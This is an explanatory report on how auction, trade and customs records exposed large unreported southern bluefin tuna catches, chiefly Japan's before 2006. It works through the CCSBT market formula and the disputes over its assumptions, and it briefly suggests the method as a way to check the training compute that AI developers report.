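# Underreported fishing catches: how market, trade and satellite data exposed them, and what this suggests for checking reported AI compute

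## How catches are reported and how other records can contradict them

Underreporting in fisheries is the gap between what fishing fleets catch and what official statistics record. Most of these statistics start with a vessel declaring its catch to a national authority, which passes totals on to international bodies. Scientists use the totals to estimate how many fish remain and how many more the fleets can safely take. The weight that a vessel, company or state declares is its *reported catch*. *Unreported catch* is caught fish that is missing from the official figures, whether or not catching it was illegal. Auction houses, warehouses and customs offices also record weights of fish for their own purposes, and researchers who compared these records with the declarations have several times found the declarations far too low.

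The method interests people who want to verify the figures AI developers report for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Outsiders often have little beyond the developer's word for that number, but chip makers and cloud companies keep sales records, as fish auctions do.

### Limits and allocations

A coastal state controls fishing in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. Tuna swim through many of these zones and the high seas between them, so no state alone can limit the catch of a tuna stock. States set limits jointly through regional fisheries management organisations, treaty bodies in which fishing nations and coastal nations agree on common rules. Five of these bodies manage tuna. Four cover several species within one part of the ocean. The fifth, the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin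 Tuna (CCSBT), has operated since 1994. Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share of southern bluefin tuna catch* (2025) describes it as unusual because it manages a single species throughout its range.

The main tool is the total allowable catch, the weight that all members together may take from a stock in a year. CCSBT set it at 20,647 tonnes a year for 2024 to 2026 and has since agreed on 23,647 tonnes for 2027 to 2029. Members divide the total among themselves, and each member's share is its *national allocation*. In the current period, Australia and Japan hold 7,295 tonnes each, and Japan transfers 48 tonnes of its share to Indonesia and South Africa. The European Union holds 13 tonnes.

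Members can carry unused allocation over to the following year, within limits. Japan's entry in CCSBT's *Annual Report to the Compliance Committee and the Extended Commission* (2025) shows that it had 7,533 tonnes available for the season that ended in March 2025, made up of 7,247 tonnes after the transfers and 286 tonnes left over from the season before. The entry reports a catch of 6,599 tonnes. Since 2018, members have also had to count discarded fish and recreational catches against their allocations.

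The standard world catch statistics come from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO). FAO compiles the catches that governments report and makes estimates where a government reports nothing. It has no inspectors at ports. *Measuring the scope and scale of illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing* (Macfadyen, 2023) cites a world total of 90.3 million tonnes for 2020. Any fish that governments leave out of their reports are likely to be missing from that total too.

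### One frozen tuna and its paperwork

Japan's 65 southern bluefin vessels kept 122,563 fish in the season to March 2025, averaging about 53 kilograms each. The vessels are longliners, which set a main line with baited hooks along its length and then haul it in. When an average fish comes aboard off Cape Town, for example, the crew remove its gills and guts, which reduces it to about 46 kilograms, then attach a numbered tag and freeze it.

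The vessel then files two records. A logbook lists the catch of every haul and is posted to the fisheries ministry in ten-day batches. A separate report, also due every ten days, gives the tag number, length, weight and sex of each fish. The people who write these records have a reason to leave fish out, because Japan gives vessels individual quotas and an unrecorded fish can earn money without using up any quota. The fine for failing to record data in the logbook is 100,000 yen, which is small given that some single tuna sell for tens of thousands of dollars, as Macfadyen notes. Few outsiders are present to notice missing entries. Scientific observers saw 22% of the Japanese catch that season, and Japan sent no patrol vessel to the Southern Hemisphere, citing more urgent needs elsewhere.

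Our tuna may stay aboard until the vessel sails home, or the crew may transfer it to a refrigerated carrier ship. About 9% of the season's catch was transferred at sea and another 6% in port. The carrier's master signs the catch monitoring form for the fish, and an observer also signs if the transfer happens at sea. The form is part of CCSBT's *catch documentation scheme* (CDS), a system of forms and tags that follows fish from capture or harvest to first sale or import. The carrier's master has no quota to protect, and so has less reason to misreport the catch, but the hold can contain fish from several vessels. Human Rights Now (2023), a Tokyo-based campaign group writing about Korean longliners in the Pacific, warns that catches are easily mixed at this point and that inspection is nearly impossible.

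In Japan, southern bluefin must be landed at one of ten designated ports, and landing it anywhere else can lead to two years in prison. Japan has told CCSBT that government officials inspect every landing at these ports and investigate further if the landed weight differs from the catch form by more than 2%. The inspector is the first person on shore to check the vessel's figures and gains nothing personally if fish go unreported, but works for a government that has to stay within a national allocation.

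The tuna goes from the quay into a cold store. *Verification of All Members' Catch* (Clarke, 2022), a study commissioned by CCSBT, found that fish landed at the port of Yaizu always do, and that the port keeps separate figures for fish later moved from cold stores to its auction. A cold store needs an accurate inventory because it is responsible to the owner for the goods, and its managers have no reason to care how large Japan's catch is. Most southern bluefin reach auction in the year they are caught or the year after, but a few arrive as much as six years later.

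Buyers and sellers at the Tokyo and Yaizu auctions both care about the weight of the fish, since an error costs one of them money. Neither the auctioneer nor the buyer has to stay within a quota, which makes auction weights attractive as evidence about catches. Tokyo's metropolitan government publishes the totals. But auction totals can include the same fish more than once, which is called *double counting*, because a seller who dislikes the price may buy the fish back and auction it again. Traders told Clarke of fish sold as many as seven times.

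If the tuna is sold abroad, the exporter sends copies of the catch form, an export form and the sales contract to Japan's Fisheries Agency, and customs officers record the shipment. An exporter with proper papers wants them to match the cargo, because a mismatch can delay the shipment, but an exporter with undocumented fish may prefer to declare another species.

### Illegal, unreported, unregulated

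Officials and campaigners often group illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing together as "IUU fishing". FAO's *International Plan of Action* (2001), a voluntary agreement among states, defines each term separately.

- *Illegal* fishing takes place in a state's waters without its permission or against its laws, or breaks the rules of a regional body to which the vessel's flag state belongs, or violates other national laws or international obligations.
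- *Unreported* fishing is fishing that a vessel has failed to report, or has misreported, in breach of national law or of a regional body's procedures.
- *Unregulated* fishing covers vessels without nationality, or from states outside a regional body, that fish in the body's area in conflict with its rules. It also covers fishing on stocks that no rules protect, where the fishing conflicts with a state's duties under international law.

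The categories overlap. A captain who falsifies a logbook commits unreported fishing, and the fishing is also illegal because the law requires an accurate logbook. Macfadyen points out that many countries do not require anyone to report discards, subsistence catches or recreational catches, so the definition of unreported fishing excludes these even when they are large. Scientists who want to know how many fish have died still need to count them. This report therefore uses "unreported catch" in the wider sense given at the start, which does not imply wrongdoing.

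*Overcatch* is catch above the limit allotted to a state or vessel, whether reported or not. Indonesia's recorded catch of southern bluefin in 2019 and 2020 exceeded its entitlement by about 457 tonnes. To make up for the excess, it is giving up 91.3 tonnes of its allocation each year from 2022 to 2026 (CCSBT, 2025). A vessel can also underreport without overcatching, for example by hiding ten tonnes and still ending the year below its limit. In Japan's southern bluefin fishery before 2006, auction records pointed to catches that were both unreported and over the limit.

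### The accounting identity

Fish that come out of the water have to end up somewhere. For one fleet over one year:

**catch = domestic sales + exports + change in stocks + discards and private use**

The change in stocks is the weight in cold stores at the end of the year minus the weight at the start, so it is negative when traders sell off old fish. Domestic sales include only the fleet's own fish, each counted once, so imports and repeat sales are subtracted first. Private use means fish that the crew eat or give away. The equation always holds for the true quantities, but seldom for the recorded ones. A *reconciliation* is a comparison of two independently kept records of the same quantity, after adjusting them to the same units, scope and period. The *residual* is the gap that remains.

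Suppose a hypothetical fleet reports a catch of 1,000 tonnes, whole weight. Traders weigh gutted fish, so an analyst multiplies their figures by 1.15, the factor Japan uses for southern bluefin, to estimate whole weight.

| Item | Gutted weight (t) | Whole weight (t) |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic sales | 800 | 920 |
| Exports | 100 | 115 |
| Rise in cold-store stocks | 40 | 46 |
| Discards and private use | – | 19 |
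| **Catch implied by these records** | | **1,100** |
| Reported catch | | 1,000 |
| **Residual** | | **100** |

A hundred tonnes seem to have gone unreported, but this residual can change even when the fleet's conduct does not. If 80 of the 800 tonnes sold were fish that went through the auction twice, removing them takes 92 tonnes of whole weight off the implied catch and leaves a residual of 8. If instead the fleet's fish lose less weight in gutting and the right conversion factor is 1.12, the implied catch drops to 1,072 tonnes and the residual to 72.

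### What makes a second record useful

A second record can test a reported catch only if it is kept independently of the catch report, covers a known share of the flow of fish, and can be converted to the same unit.

Records that seem independent may share a source. Japan's Fisheries Agency checks logbooks against the ten-day reports, but both come from the same vessel, and a fish deliberately left out of one will be missing from the other. Catch documents can have a similar problem. CCSBT found more than 20 New Zealand documents from 2024 on which the same person had both certified and validated the entries, although the rules separate those roles. CCSBT's *Secretariat's Japanese Market Analyses 2025* (2025) describes how the commission's secretariat also compares members' national catch reports with catch documents and trade statistics. The trade statistics are the stronger test because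 customs records, unlike catch documents, do not start with the fisher.

To estimate a fleet's catch from a partial record, an analyst has to know how much of the catch the record covers. If the analyst doubles an auction's total on the assumption that it handles half of the fleet's fish, but the true share is 60%, the estimate will be a fifth too high. Japan looks like a good place to watch the southern bluefin trade as a whole, because CCSBT's *Distribution of Southern Bluefin Tuna in Japanese and Global markets* (2024) puts the share of the world's documented southern bluefin that entered the Japanese market in 2023 at 87%, though that figure leaves out undocumented fish entirely. It is less clear how much of the fish passes through any one set of markets within Japan. Government surveys of traders put the proportion of the Japanese catch sold through municipal wholesale markets at 77%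 in 2012 and 48% in 2018, but Clarke doubts that the surveys measure quite the right thing, since some of the fish classed as sold outside these markets may have passed through them first.

Records of the same catch can disagree because of how the fish were weighed or how their weights were converted. In 2024 South Africa's catch documents implied a catch 46% above the one it reported. The calculation used CCSBT's default factor of 1.8 to convert the weight of dressed fish, which have parts already cut away, into whole weight. South Africa had weighed 6,216 fish between 2019 and 2024 and found a factor of 1.28. CCSBT calculated that with this factor, the documents came within 8% of the reported commercial catch. The secretariat also matched some 62,000 tagged tuna in Japanese markets to their catch documents. The two weights differed by 20% or more for about 18% of the fish, possibly because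 scales are unreliable on a moving ship.

### Why a residual does not identify a culprit

In *Japanese market update 2009*, Phillips and Begg (2009) did this kind of reconciliation for the Australian government. Japanese vessels, including those in joint ventures, had reported 4,312 tonnes of southern bluefin for 2006. Sales at Tokyo and Yaizu implied 6,950 or 7,777 tonnes, depending on the assumption about double counting, which left a gap of 2,638 or 3,465 tonnes. Either gap is large enough to need explaining, but it doesn't identify a particular vessel because an auction total combines fish from many boats, owners and traders. The extra fish could have come from Japanese crews who hid part of their catch, or from foreign vessels whose fish was sold as Japanese. Some of the gap could also come from errors in the assumptions, as with South Africa's conversion factor.

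It is harder still to infer intent from a total. Tokyo's market statistics for 2021 include 118 tonnes of fresh southern bluefin of domestic origin, although Japan's fleet freezes all the southern bluefin it catches. Clarke checked the daily records but could not establish whose fish these were. The published figure would be the same whether a clerk ticked the wrong box or a seller misdescribed the fish. To trace a quantity to a person, investigators need records of individual vessels or fish, such as tags, observers' notes, or the positions that ships broadcast by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS).

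A residual of zero does not rule out underreporting either. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, and Macfadyen observes that trade records do not include fish eaten in the country that caught it.

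## The southern bluefin tuna case: auction sales against reported catches

Through the 1990s and early 2000s, Japan reported southern bluefin catches close to its national allocation, while Japanese markets sold more of the fish than the reported catches and imports could account for. Scientists had worried about unreported catches since the early 1990s, but CCSBT's members did not formally compare the market and catch records until 2006. Polacheck and Davies (2008) give a detailed public account in *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna*. Both worked for CSIRO, the national research agency of Australia, which was a party to the dispute, but they took their market figures from CCSBT's published meeting reports.

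### When the limits began to bind

Commercial fleets have caught southern bluefin since the 1950s. Australian boats caught young fish near the surface, and Japanese boats used longlines. A large part of the Australian surface fishery collapsed in the late 1970s, and tagging studies in the 1980s showed that boats were catching a very high share of the juveniles. Australia began cutting its catch in 1984. In 1985 Australia, Japan and New Zealand, which already managed the stock informally, set a total allowable catch and divided it among themselves.

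At first the limit made no difference to Japan, whose longliners reported that they could not catch enough fish to reach it. It began to restrict them in 1989, when the three countries cut the total by about half. Japan's allocation then stayed essentially unchanged at 6,065 tonnes through 2006. By 1991 Polacheck and another scientist, Klaer, were warning that a restrictive quota gives crews a reason to discard fish or leave them out of their logbooks, though most early concern was about fleets outside the agreement.

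Japan also openly exceeded its old level in 1998 and 1999, when it raised its catch for an "experimental fishing programme" that the other members had not agreed to. The dispute reached the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Japan included the experimental catches in its official figures, so they are not part of the unreported total.

### From a surveillance flight to a joint review

In December 1996 the crew of a surveillance flight found at least 50 tuna longliners in a prime southern bluefin ground that the Japanese government had closed to fishing. Forty of the vessels were Japanese, several were Korean, and the rest were not identified. Korea had not yet joined CCSBT.

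The flight found dozens of vessels fishing where none should have been, which showed that large catches could go unreported. It covered a limited area on a single day, so it could not establish how many tonnes the vessels had taken. Japan added some regulations for its fleet, but CCSBT made no substantive change to its monitoring and set up no independent check on catches.

The sighting changed the scientific argument. In 1997 CCSBT's scientific committee agreed that the true catch was a major source of uncertainty in its stock estimates. Polacheck and his colleagues ran some assessments with catches above the official figures, while other scientists used only the official figures. The committee could not agree on how much catch was missing, which was one of the disagreements that kept it from reaching a common view of the stock in the late 1990s.

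At about the same time, critics of the official figures pointed to auction data suggesting that Japanese markets sold substantially more southern bluefin than all the national allocations combined allowed. The committee asked for and received a proper analysis, but its authors withdrew it because of doubts about the market statistics and how to interpret them. The doubts were reasonable, since double counting and long storage distort the totals and the same markets also sell imported and farmed fish. But the withdrawal left the official catch figures in place, and the next formal analysis did not come until 2005.

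That year the Australian tuna industry gave its government new documents and calculations, and the government commissioned an independent analysis of Japanese auction data. Australia presented the results to the scientific committee in September and the full commission in October. It produced the paper for the scientific committee during the meeting. Members used the paper to support conclusions they had agreed on but did not agree to make it a formal meeting document. A year later, Polacheck, Basson and colleagues (2006) were still trying to settle the standing of such papers in *The Status of Cited Working Papers and Attachment 3*.

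CCSBT's scientists had advised its members to cut the world catch, then assumed to be 14,930 tonnes, by 5,000 tonnes in 2006 or by 7,160 tonnes in 2007. The October 2005 meeting ended without a cut, according to Japan for Sustainability's *No Agreement Reached on Southern Bluefin Tuna Catch Reduction* (2006). Australia and Japan did agree to an independent review of the market data to establish whether unreported catches had occurred, over what period and from what source. They also agreed to a review of Australia's tuna farms. CCSBT's *Draft Agenda* (2006) for a special meeting in Canberra that July listed both reviews and a possible cut in catches for 2007.

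### What the market review found

The market panel could not agree on one estimate, so it gave CCSBT two, called Case 1 and Case 2. *SBT Stock Assessment and Projection under Overcatch Scenarios Using the Operating Model* (Kurota, Butterworth and Sakai, 2006) attributes Case 1 to Lou and Hidaka and Case 2 to Bergen and Kageyama. CCSBT's scientists then converted sales into catches by year, assuming that traders sold about 70% of a year's catch in one year and 30% in the next.

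The gap was very large in both cases. Polacheck and Davies put unreported catch at about 178,000 tonnes for 1985 to 2005. They put overcatch, the amount by which estimated catches exceeded the members' agreed national allocations, at about 133,000 tonnes for 1994 to 2005. That overcatch averages about 11,000 tonnes a year, at a time when Japan's whole allocation was 6,065 tonnes.

For 1984 to 1988, the market figures nearly matched Japan's reported total, implying catches 3% below it in one case and 7% above it in the other. But from 1990 onward, the missing catch was larger in total than the reported catch, and in some years it was more than twice as large.

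This timing is some of the best evidence that the gap was real. A constant error in the method, such as auctioneers counting a fixed share of tuna twice, would also have produced a gap in the mid-1980s. An explanation without unreported fish would need an error that was negligible until the end of the 1980s and then grew large enough to double the apparent catch, just when the limit first gave crews a reason to hide fish. Trading practices might have changed around then, but they would have had to change a great deal to have this effect.

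The argument depends on the 1980s estimates, which are weak. Polacheck and Davies warn that the analysts had little direct data for the years before 2000, and they single out the share of tuna that traders sold outside the wholesale markets. If that share was larger than the panel assumed, the total gap between true and reported catches was bigger, and substantial underreporting was already going on through most of the 1980s. In that case, quotas could not explain why the underreporting began. Polacheck and Davies suggest tax as a possible motive for that earlier period, but have no evidence that it was the actual one.

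The timing also does not establish which fleets caught the unreported fish. In *Assessment of IUU fishing for Southern Bluefin Tuna*, Polacheck (2012) still described this as uncertain, but noted that CCSBT's scientists worked on the assumption that Japanese longliners had taken a significant proportion.

### What Japan admitted

Japan admitted much less than the market figures implied. In its official account, in CCSBT's *Review of Japanese SBT Fisheries in the 2005 Fishing Season* (2006), Japan gave its 2005 catch as 7,855 tonnes, 1,790 tonnes over its allocation. It did not change its figures for earlier seasons.

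| Season | Japan's limit (t) | Reported catch (t) | Difference (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 6,421 | 6,647 | +226 |
| 2002 | 6,065 | 6,192 | +127 |
| 2003 | 5,839 | 5,770 | −69 |
| 2004 | 6,007 | 5,982 | −25 |
| 2005 | 6,065 | 7,855 | +1,790 |

Japan lowered its 2003 limit by 226 tonnes to make up for its excess catch in 2001. It took 127 tonnes off the 2004 limit for the excess in 2002, then added back the 69 tonnes that its vessels had left uncaught in 2003. These accounts showed Japan repaying small excesses to the tonne, yet both market cases implied that thousands of tonnes a year were missing from them. However careful its bookkeeping, the ministry could not correct for catches that vessels had never declared.

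In Japan's 2005 figures, the catches listed for its three regulated high-seas grounds add up to 7,169 tonnes, 686 tonnes less than the total it declared. Vessels may have caught the rest elsewhere, but Japan did not explain the difference.

An official of Japan's Fisheries Agency explained the government's position more fully in an October 2006 Reuters story carried by the NZ Herald. The official put the 2005 excess at 1,500 tonnes, conceded that Japan "may have overfished a bit in other years", and mainly blamed sloppy record-keeping. That is a poor explanation for the gap in the market data, though it might account for one bad season. Careless record-keeping should sometimes overstate the catch, but the estimated gap ran in the same direction from 1990 onward. Polacheck and Davies also cite a 2007 interview in which a representative of Japan's tuna fishing cooperatives acknowledged unreported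 catches. They take this as support for the view that much of the missing fish was Japanese.

### What Australian officials alleged

A much larger accusation became public before Japan's admission. On 12 August 2006, United Press International's *Japan allegedly stole huge amount of tuna* reported on an interview that Richard McLoughlin, managing director of the Australian Fisheries Management Authority, had given to the Sydney Morning Herald. McLoughlin alleged that Japan's fishers, along with foreign suppliers, had taken up to three times the country's quota in each of the previous 20 years. He valued the fish he said "the Japanese" had stolen at $2 billion.

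McLoughlin's claim went beyond the market evidence. The panel's estimates showed little or no gap before 1989, so they do not support an excess in all 20 years. The amount is also too high if it applies to every year, since catching three times a quota of 6,065 tonnes would mean about 243,000 tonnes of excess over two decades, not 178,000. "Up to" allows for smaller amounts, and the panel's estimates do reach the level he described in some single years. But he also treated the fleet's identity as settled by saying that "the Japanese" had stolen the fish.

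World Fishing reported that Australia's fisheries minister, Eric Abetz, also said after the October meeting that an independent review had confirmed a Japanese overcatch of up to 178,000 tonnes, worth $6 billion to $8 billion. The tonnage matches the panel's, but the panel was estimating unreported longline catch from fleets that CCSBT had not fully identified. The two officials' dollar values differ by a factor of three or four and add nothing to the evidence. Reuters gave an average Tokyo auction price of 2,000 yen a kilogram for 2006, at which 178,000 tonnes would be worth 356 billion yen, or roughly US$3 billion at the time.

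### The parallel review of Australia's tuna farms

Japan also had a complaint about Australia's reported catch. Australian boats net young tuna, and companies fatten them in pens at Port Lincoln in South Australia before selling them, mostly to Japan. The catch that counts against Australia's allocation is the weight of the fish before fattening. The live tuna are not all weighed, so the industry estimated their average weight from samples of 40 fish. If the sampled fish were lighter than the rest, Australia would underreport its catch even if nobody concealed any fish.

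At the October 2005 meeting, Japan's Fisheries Agency presented its own analysis of the farmed fish's growth rate, based partly on trade data. The method is similar to the auction check. Importers know how much the fish weigh at sale, and biologists know roughly how much weight a tuna can gain in a pen. If the reported starting weights imply impossibly fast growth, the fish were probably heavier at capture than the farms declared.

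The 2006 farm review is also confidential, and the public documents do not contain an agreed total to compare with the 178,000 tonnes. They do show the range that CCSBT's scientists considered worth testing. Kurota and colleagues ran their stock model with the farm catch raised by 10%, 20% and 33%, and called the last of these the maximum farm anomaly. These increases are scenarios rather than findings, and would add about 530 to 1,740 tonnes a year if applied to Australia's entire allocation of 5,265 tonnes. If the highest is right, Australia's annual excess would have been about as large as the one Japan admitted for 2005, but far smaller than the gap in the market data.

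CCSBT left Australia's allocation unchanged, and the argument about the farms went on for years. One proposed remedy was stereo video, which uses two cameras to film the live fish so that an analyst can measure their length and estimate their weight. In 2013 Australia postponed it until an automated version was available, because its new government considered the manual version too costly for the industry. Japan and New Zealand objected, according to OPRT's *Australia Postpones Stereo Video Usage* (2013). OPRT, a tuna industry body, sided with Japan and accused Australia of disregarding a promise.

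### What confidentiality cost

CCSBT's rules of procedure made the market report confidential. New Zealand's fisheries minister, Jim Anderton, said in Scoop's *New Zealand deeply concerned about bluefin tuna* (2006) that the details of both reviews would remain confidential while the commission considered them. That reason no longer applied after the commission made its decisions in October, but the reports stayed confidential. CCSBT's *List of Documents* (2006) for the July meeting includes a summary and a full version of each review. The public archive page for the same meeting, CCSBT's *Special Meeting of the Commission* (2006), offers other papers from the list but none of those four.

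A promise of secrecy may have made it easier for the two governments to agree to the reviews, but it also meant that nobody outside CCSBT could examine the assumptions that had divided the panel. Polacheck and Davies, who wanted to warn scientists working on other tuna stocks, had to reconstruct the results from meeting reports. The results mattered to those scientists because the main assessments of tropical tuna rely on logbooks from the same Japanese longline fleet.

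Without the report, the public had only what officials chose to disclose, and the figures varied widely between countries. Australians heard of 178,000 tonnes over 20 years. An IPS story on the reaction in Japan said the October agreement was based on evidence that Japan had caught 1,800 tonnes more than permitted, about 1% of the Australian figure. Both numbers came from official sources. Polacheck later called for reform of the scientific bodies of tuna commissions, including greater transparency and a different burden of proof.

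### The cut in Japan's allocation

CCSBT's members met in Miyazaki, Japan, from 10 to 13 October 2006, with Japan and Australia each accusing the other of exceeding its limit. The secretariat set out their decisions in *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2007). Japan's allocation fell from 6,065 to 3,000 tonnes a year for 2007 to 2011. Australia kept its 5,265 tonnes for 2007 to 2009, and New Zealand, Korea and Taiwan also kept their nominal limits. The new total was 11,810 tonnes.

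Japan gave up 3,065 tonnes a year, or 15,325 tonnes over the five years. That is more than eight times the excess it had admitted, but less than an eighth of the 133,000 tonnes by which the market figures exceeded national allocations. If the cut was meant as repayment, it matches neither figure for what Japan owed. The secretariat listed it among "interim management measures", a term that implies no blame. But Polacheck and Davies took the size of the cut as a sign that the members believed Japanese vessels had taken much of the missing fish. The Fisheries Agency official told Reuters that Japan "had no choice but to accept the decision".

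Kurota and colleagues found that adding the unreported catches raised their model's estimate of the stock, because only a larger stock could have supplied so much fish for so long. Under Case 2, the estimated weight of spawning fish in 2006 rose from about 60,000 to about 99,000 tonnes. The estimate of the stock before fishing also rose, so the spawning stock was below a tenth of its original size with or without the added catches. The catch limit needed to keep the spawning stock from declining between 2004 and 2014 rose from about 6,000 to about 10,000 tonnes.

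Fishing states could take this as good news only if they could trust future catch reports. A limit of 10,000 tonnes protects the stock only if vessels catch no more than that. CCSBT's scientists therefore advised in 2007 that members had to eliminate all unreported and underreported catches for the stock to have a high probability of rebuilding.

### New rules for vessels, ports and buyers

Japan had started to change its system before the panel's report reached the July meeting. Under the old rules, vessels periodically reported their catches to the Fisheries Agency, which closed the season when the national total reached the limit. A crew that underreported its catch could prolong the season for everyone. In 2005 three patrol vessels covered the grounds and scientific observers saw 4% of the fleet's reported southern bluefin catch, but the fleet still exceeded its allocation by nearly a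 third.

The new rules took effect on 1 April 2006. The government gave 142 vessels individual quotas and required crews to tag every southern bluefin they caught with a serial number and the vessel's call sign. Crews could land the fish only at eight designated ports (now ten), where government inspectors would check every landing. Knowingly buying or processing illegal fish also became a crime for companies, punishable by up to two years in prison and a fine of 500,000 yen. Vessels guilty of serious offences could lose their southern bluefin quota for five years.

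These rules addressed the old system's weaknesses more directly than a lower national catch limit could have, because an inspector who finds an untagged fish has evidence against a particular vessel or trader. Japan had also promised to limit its catch to 4,523 tonnes in 2006. It later reported in CCSBT's *Review of Japanese SBT Fisheries in the 2006 Fishing Season* (2006) that 133 vessels had caught 3,693 tonnes.

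The members also agreed in Miyazaki on measures that covered other fleets, which were to put observers on all carrier ships that receive tuna at sea, make satellite monitoring of vessels compulsory, and develop a catch documentation scheme. They promised to share quota and catch data for individual companies or vessels, which would let people outside a national system see more than the national total.

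### The fishery in 2025 and 2026

Japan's current allocation of 7,295 tonnes is nearly two and a half times the level set in 2006 and about a fifth above the earlier 6,065 tonnes. The total allowable catch rose from 12,449 tonnes in 2014 to 20,647 tonnes in 2026. Since 2011 CCSBT has used a management procedure, a rule agreed in advance that turns data on the stock into a recommended limit, so the increases suggest that the stock is growing, although catch limits don't measure it directly. The further rise agreed for 2027 is 3,000 tonnes, the largest single increase the procedure allowed when CCSBT's scientists described it in 2013.

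Reporting problems persist, though the recent ones CCSBT has recorded are much smaller. CCSBT (2025) notes that Indonesia reported catching about 20 tonnes less in 2024 than it was entitled to, but sent data on part of its small-scale catch so late that the total remained uncertain.

Japan now supports wider use of market data, the kind of evidence that exposed the gap in its own figures. In 2019 it promised a plan to compare Japanese market data with the catches of all members. CCSBT's scientists gave most of the plan preliminary support in 2020, and members approved a version in 2023. The secretariat has since submitted its market comparisons to CCSBT's compliance committee. Its 2025 analysis is public, unlike the panel's 2006 report.

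## From auction weights to tonnes caught: the market formula step by step

The 2006 market panel's method, the *market formula*, uses the weight of frozen southern bluefin sold at Japanese wholesale markets to estimate the weight that Japanese vessels caught. The panel's report is still confidential, but outsiders can repeat the method because Phillips and Begg applied it to newer sales figures in 2009 and listed the percentages they had taken from it. Several of the formula's inputs come from interviews or expert judgement, and different choices can change the estimate by thousands of tonnes.

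### Japan's 2006 catch, worked from the auctions

Tokyo's wholesale markets sold 6,722 tonnes of frozen southern bluefin in 2006, and Yaizu's sold 756 tonnes. Both figures include fish that Japanese vessels did not catch and fish that passed through the markets more than once. Phillips and Begg removed these from each market's total, then added an allowance for Japanese fish that never reached a wholesale market. Their Case 1 figures, in tonnes of gutted fish, are:

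| Step | Tokyo | Yaizu |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen southern bluefin sold | 6,722 | 756 |
| Farmed fish (6.48% in Tokyo, none in Yaizu) | −436 | 0 |
| Double counting (6.7% in Tokyo, 64.5% in Yaizu) | −450 | −488 |
| Imported wild fish (5% of what is left) | −292 | −13 |
| Fresh domestic fish | −16 | 0 |
| **Japanese wild fish sold in the market** | **5,529** | **255** |
| Sales outside the markets | +976 | +45 |
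| **Total** | **6,505** | **300** |

The farmed fish are Australian, and the imported wild fish come mostly from Korean and Taiwanese longliners. Subtracting the fresh fish looks like a mistake, because the starting figure covers only frozen fish and later versions of the formula add fresh fish instead. The subtraction changes the final estimate by only about four tonnes.

The panel assumed that traders sold 85% of Japanese fish inside the wholesale markets and 15% outside. Dividing Tokyo's 5,529 tonnes by 0.85 therefore gives total sales of 6,505 tonnes. This adds 976 tonnes, or nearly 18% of market sales. Adding 15% to the market figure would add only 829 tonnes, which is too low because the 15% is a share of total sales.

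Together the two markets account for 6,805 tonnes. In 2005 they handled 78.96% of the frozen wild southern bluefin sold at the 14 markets in the panel's calculations, and Phillips and Begg assumed this share had not changed. Dividing by 0.7896 gives 8,618 tonnes for all 14 markets. Multiplying by 1.15 converts this to a whole weight of 9,910 tonnes, and adding 78 tonnes of exports brings the total to 9,988 tonnes.

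That total is the weight of Japanese fish sold in 2006, which is different from the weight caught that year, because frozen tuna can stay in storage for a long time. Data from Tokyo's Tsukiji market suggested that 7% of the fish on sale in a given year came from the same year's catch, 86% from the year before and 7% from the year before that. Fish caught in 2006 could therefore appear in the sales of 2006, 2007 or 2008. Phillips and Begg worked through the same steps for the two later years, which came to 6,782 and 5,970 tonnes, and took the matching share of each:

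**(7% × 9,988) + (86% × 6,782) + (7% × 5,970) = 699 + 5,833 + 418 = 6,950 tonnes**

Japanese vessels, including those in joint ventures, had reported 4,312 tonnes, so the residual is 2,638 tonnes.

Assigning sales to the year of catch more than halves the residual here. Comparing 2006 sales directly with the 2006 catch would have produced a residual of 5,676 tonnes, because most of the fish sold in 2006 had been caught the year before, when Japan's old reporting rules still applied.

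The method also gave residuals of 2,913 tonnes for 2007 and 1,047 tonnes for 2008. The 2008 figure is weak because, on these assumptions, only 418 tonnes of that year's catch had reached the market by the end of 2008, and Phillips and Begg multiplied this by ten to estimate the whole catch.

### Case 2 and the argument over double counting

The panel's two cases differ in how much of the market weight they treat as double counting. A fish can be counted twice because a market records it whole and then again after processing, or because a trader moves it from one market to another. Case 1 deducts both kinds of double counting, while Case 2 deducts only the kind caused by processing, which lowers the deduction to 1.8% in Tokyo and 17% in Yaizu.

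With these smaller deductions, Phillips and Begg's estimate of the 2006 catch rises to 7,777 tonnes and the residual to 3,465. Yaizu accounts for just over half of the difference in 2006 sales between the two cases, although it sold only a tenth of the fish. Traders process tuna at Yaizu and send it on to nearby markets, so repeats are plausible there, but it is hard to say whether they make up a sixth of the weight or nearly two-thirds.

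Case 1 is better in principle because it accounts for a kind of repeat counting that Case 2 leaves in the total, but its percentages may still be wrong. Clarke (2022), in *Verification of All Members' Catch through Monitoring of Southern Bluefin Tuna Product*, found that the panel had used different methods for different markets, and described those methods as "confusing, subjective and difficult to replicate".

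The 827-tonne difference between the cases reflects only one of several uncertainties, because both use the same assumptions about farmed fish, imports and sales outside the markets. The cases are therefore not lower and upper limits for the catch.

### Australia and Japan on updating the inputs

Japan began changing the inputs in 2008. It told CCSBT's compliance committee that data from Tsukiji showed larger shares of farmed and imported fish than the panel had assumed. For 2007 sales, Japan put the farmed share at 32% and the imported share of the remaining fish at 17%. For 2008 it used 36% and 30%.

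These changes are enough to remove almost all of the 2006 residual. With Japan's shares and the rest of Case 1 unchanged, sales of Japanese fish in 2007 come to about 4,100 tonnes instead of 6,782. Sales in 2008 drop to about 2,900 tonnes. If the 2006 sales figure stays the same, the estimated 2006 catch falls from 6,950 to about 4,430 tonnes, little more than 100 tonnes above the reported catch.

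Phillips and Begg, writing for the Australian government, accepted that the panel's inputs might need updating after Japan's 2006 reforms, but recommended keeping them until members could examine the new evidence together. Japan had not explained how many wholesalers it had interviewed, how representative they were or how many days a month it had surveyed them. Phillips and Begg also thought it very unlikely that the mix of fish inside the markets had changed while the share of Japanese fish sold outside them had stayed at 15%. They warned that if imports really exceeded 30% of market sales, the formula might imply more imported fish than customs had recorded.

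Later evidence supports Japan's position on imports. Clarke compared Japan's market-based estimates of imports from countries other than Australia with customs records. The two were similar in the early years, and from 2013 to 2019 the estimates were about two-thirds of recorded imports, not above them as Phillips and Begg had feared. Japan's figures also came from regular sampling at Tokyo auctions, whereas an Australian submission in 2015 used an imported share of 13% for Tokyo, based on a one-day visit to Tsukiji in July 2014. According to CCSBT's catch documents, the imported share of frozen wild fish entering Japan that year was 47%.

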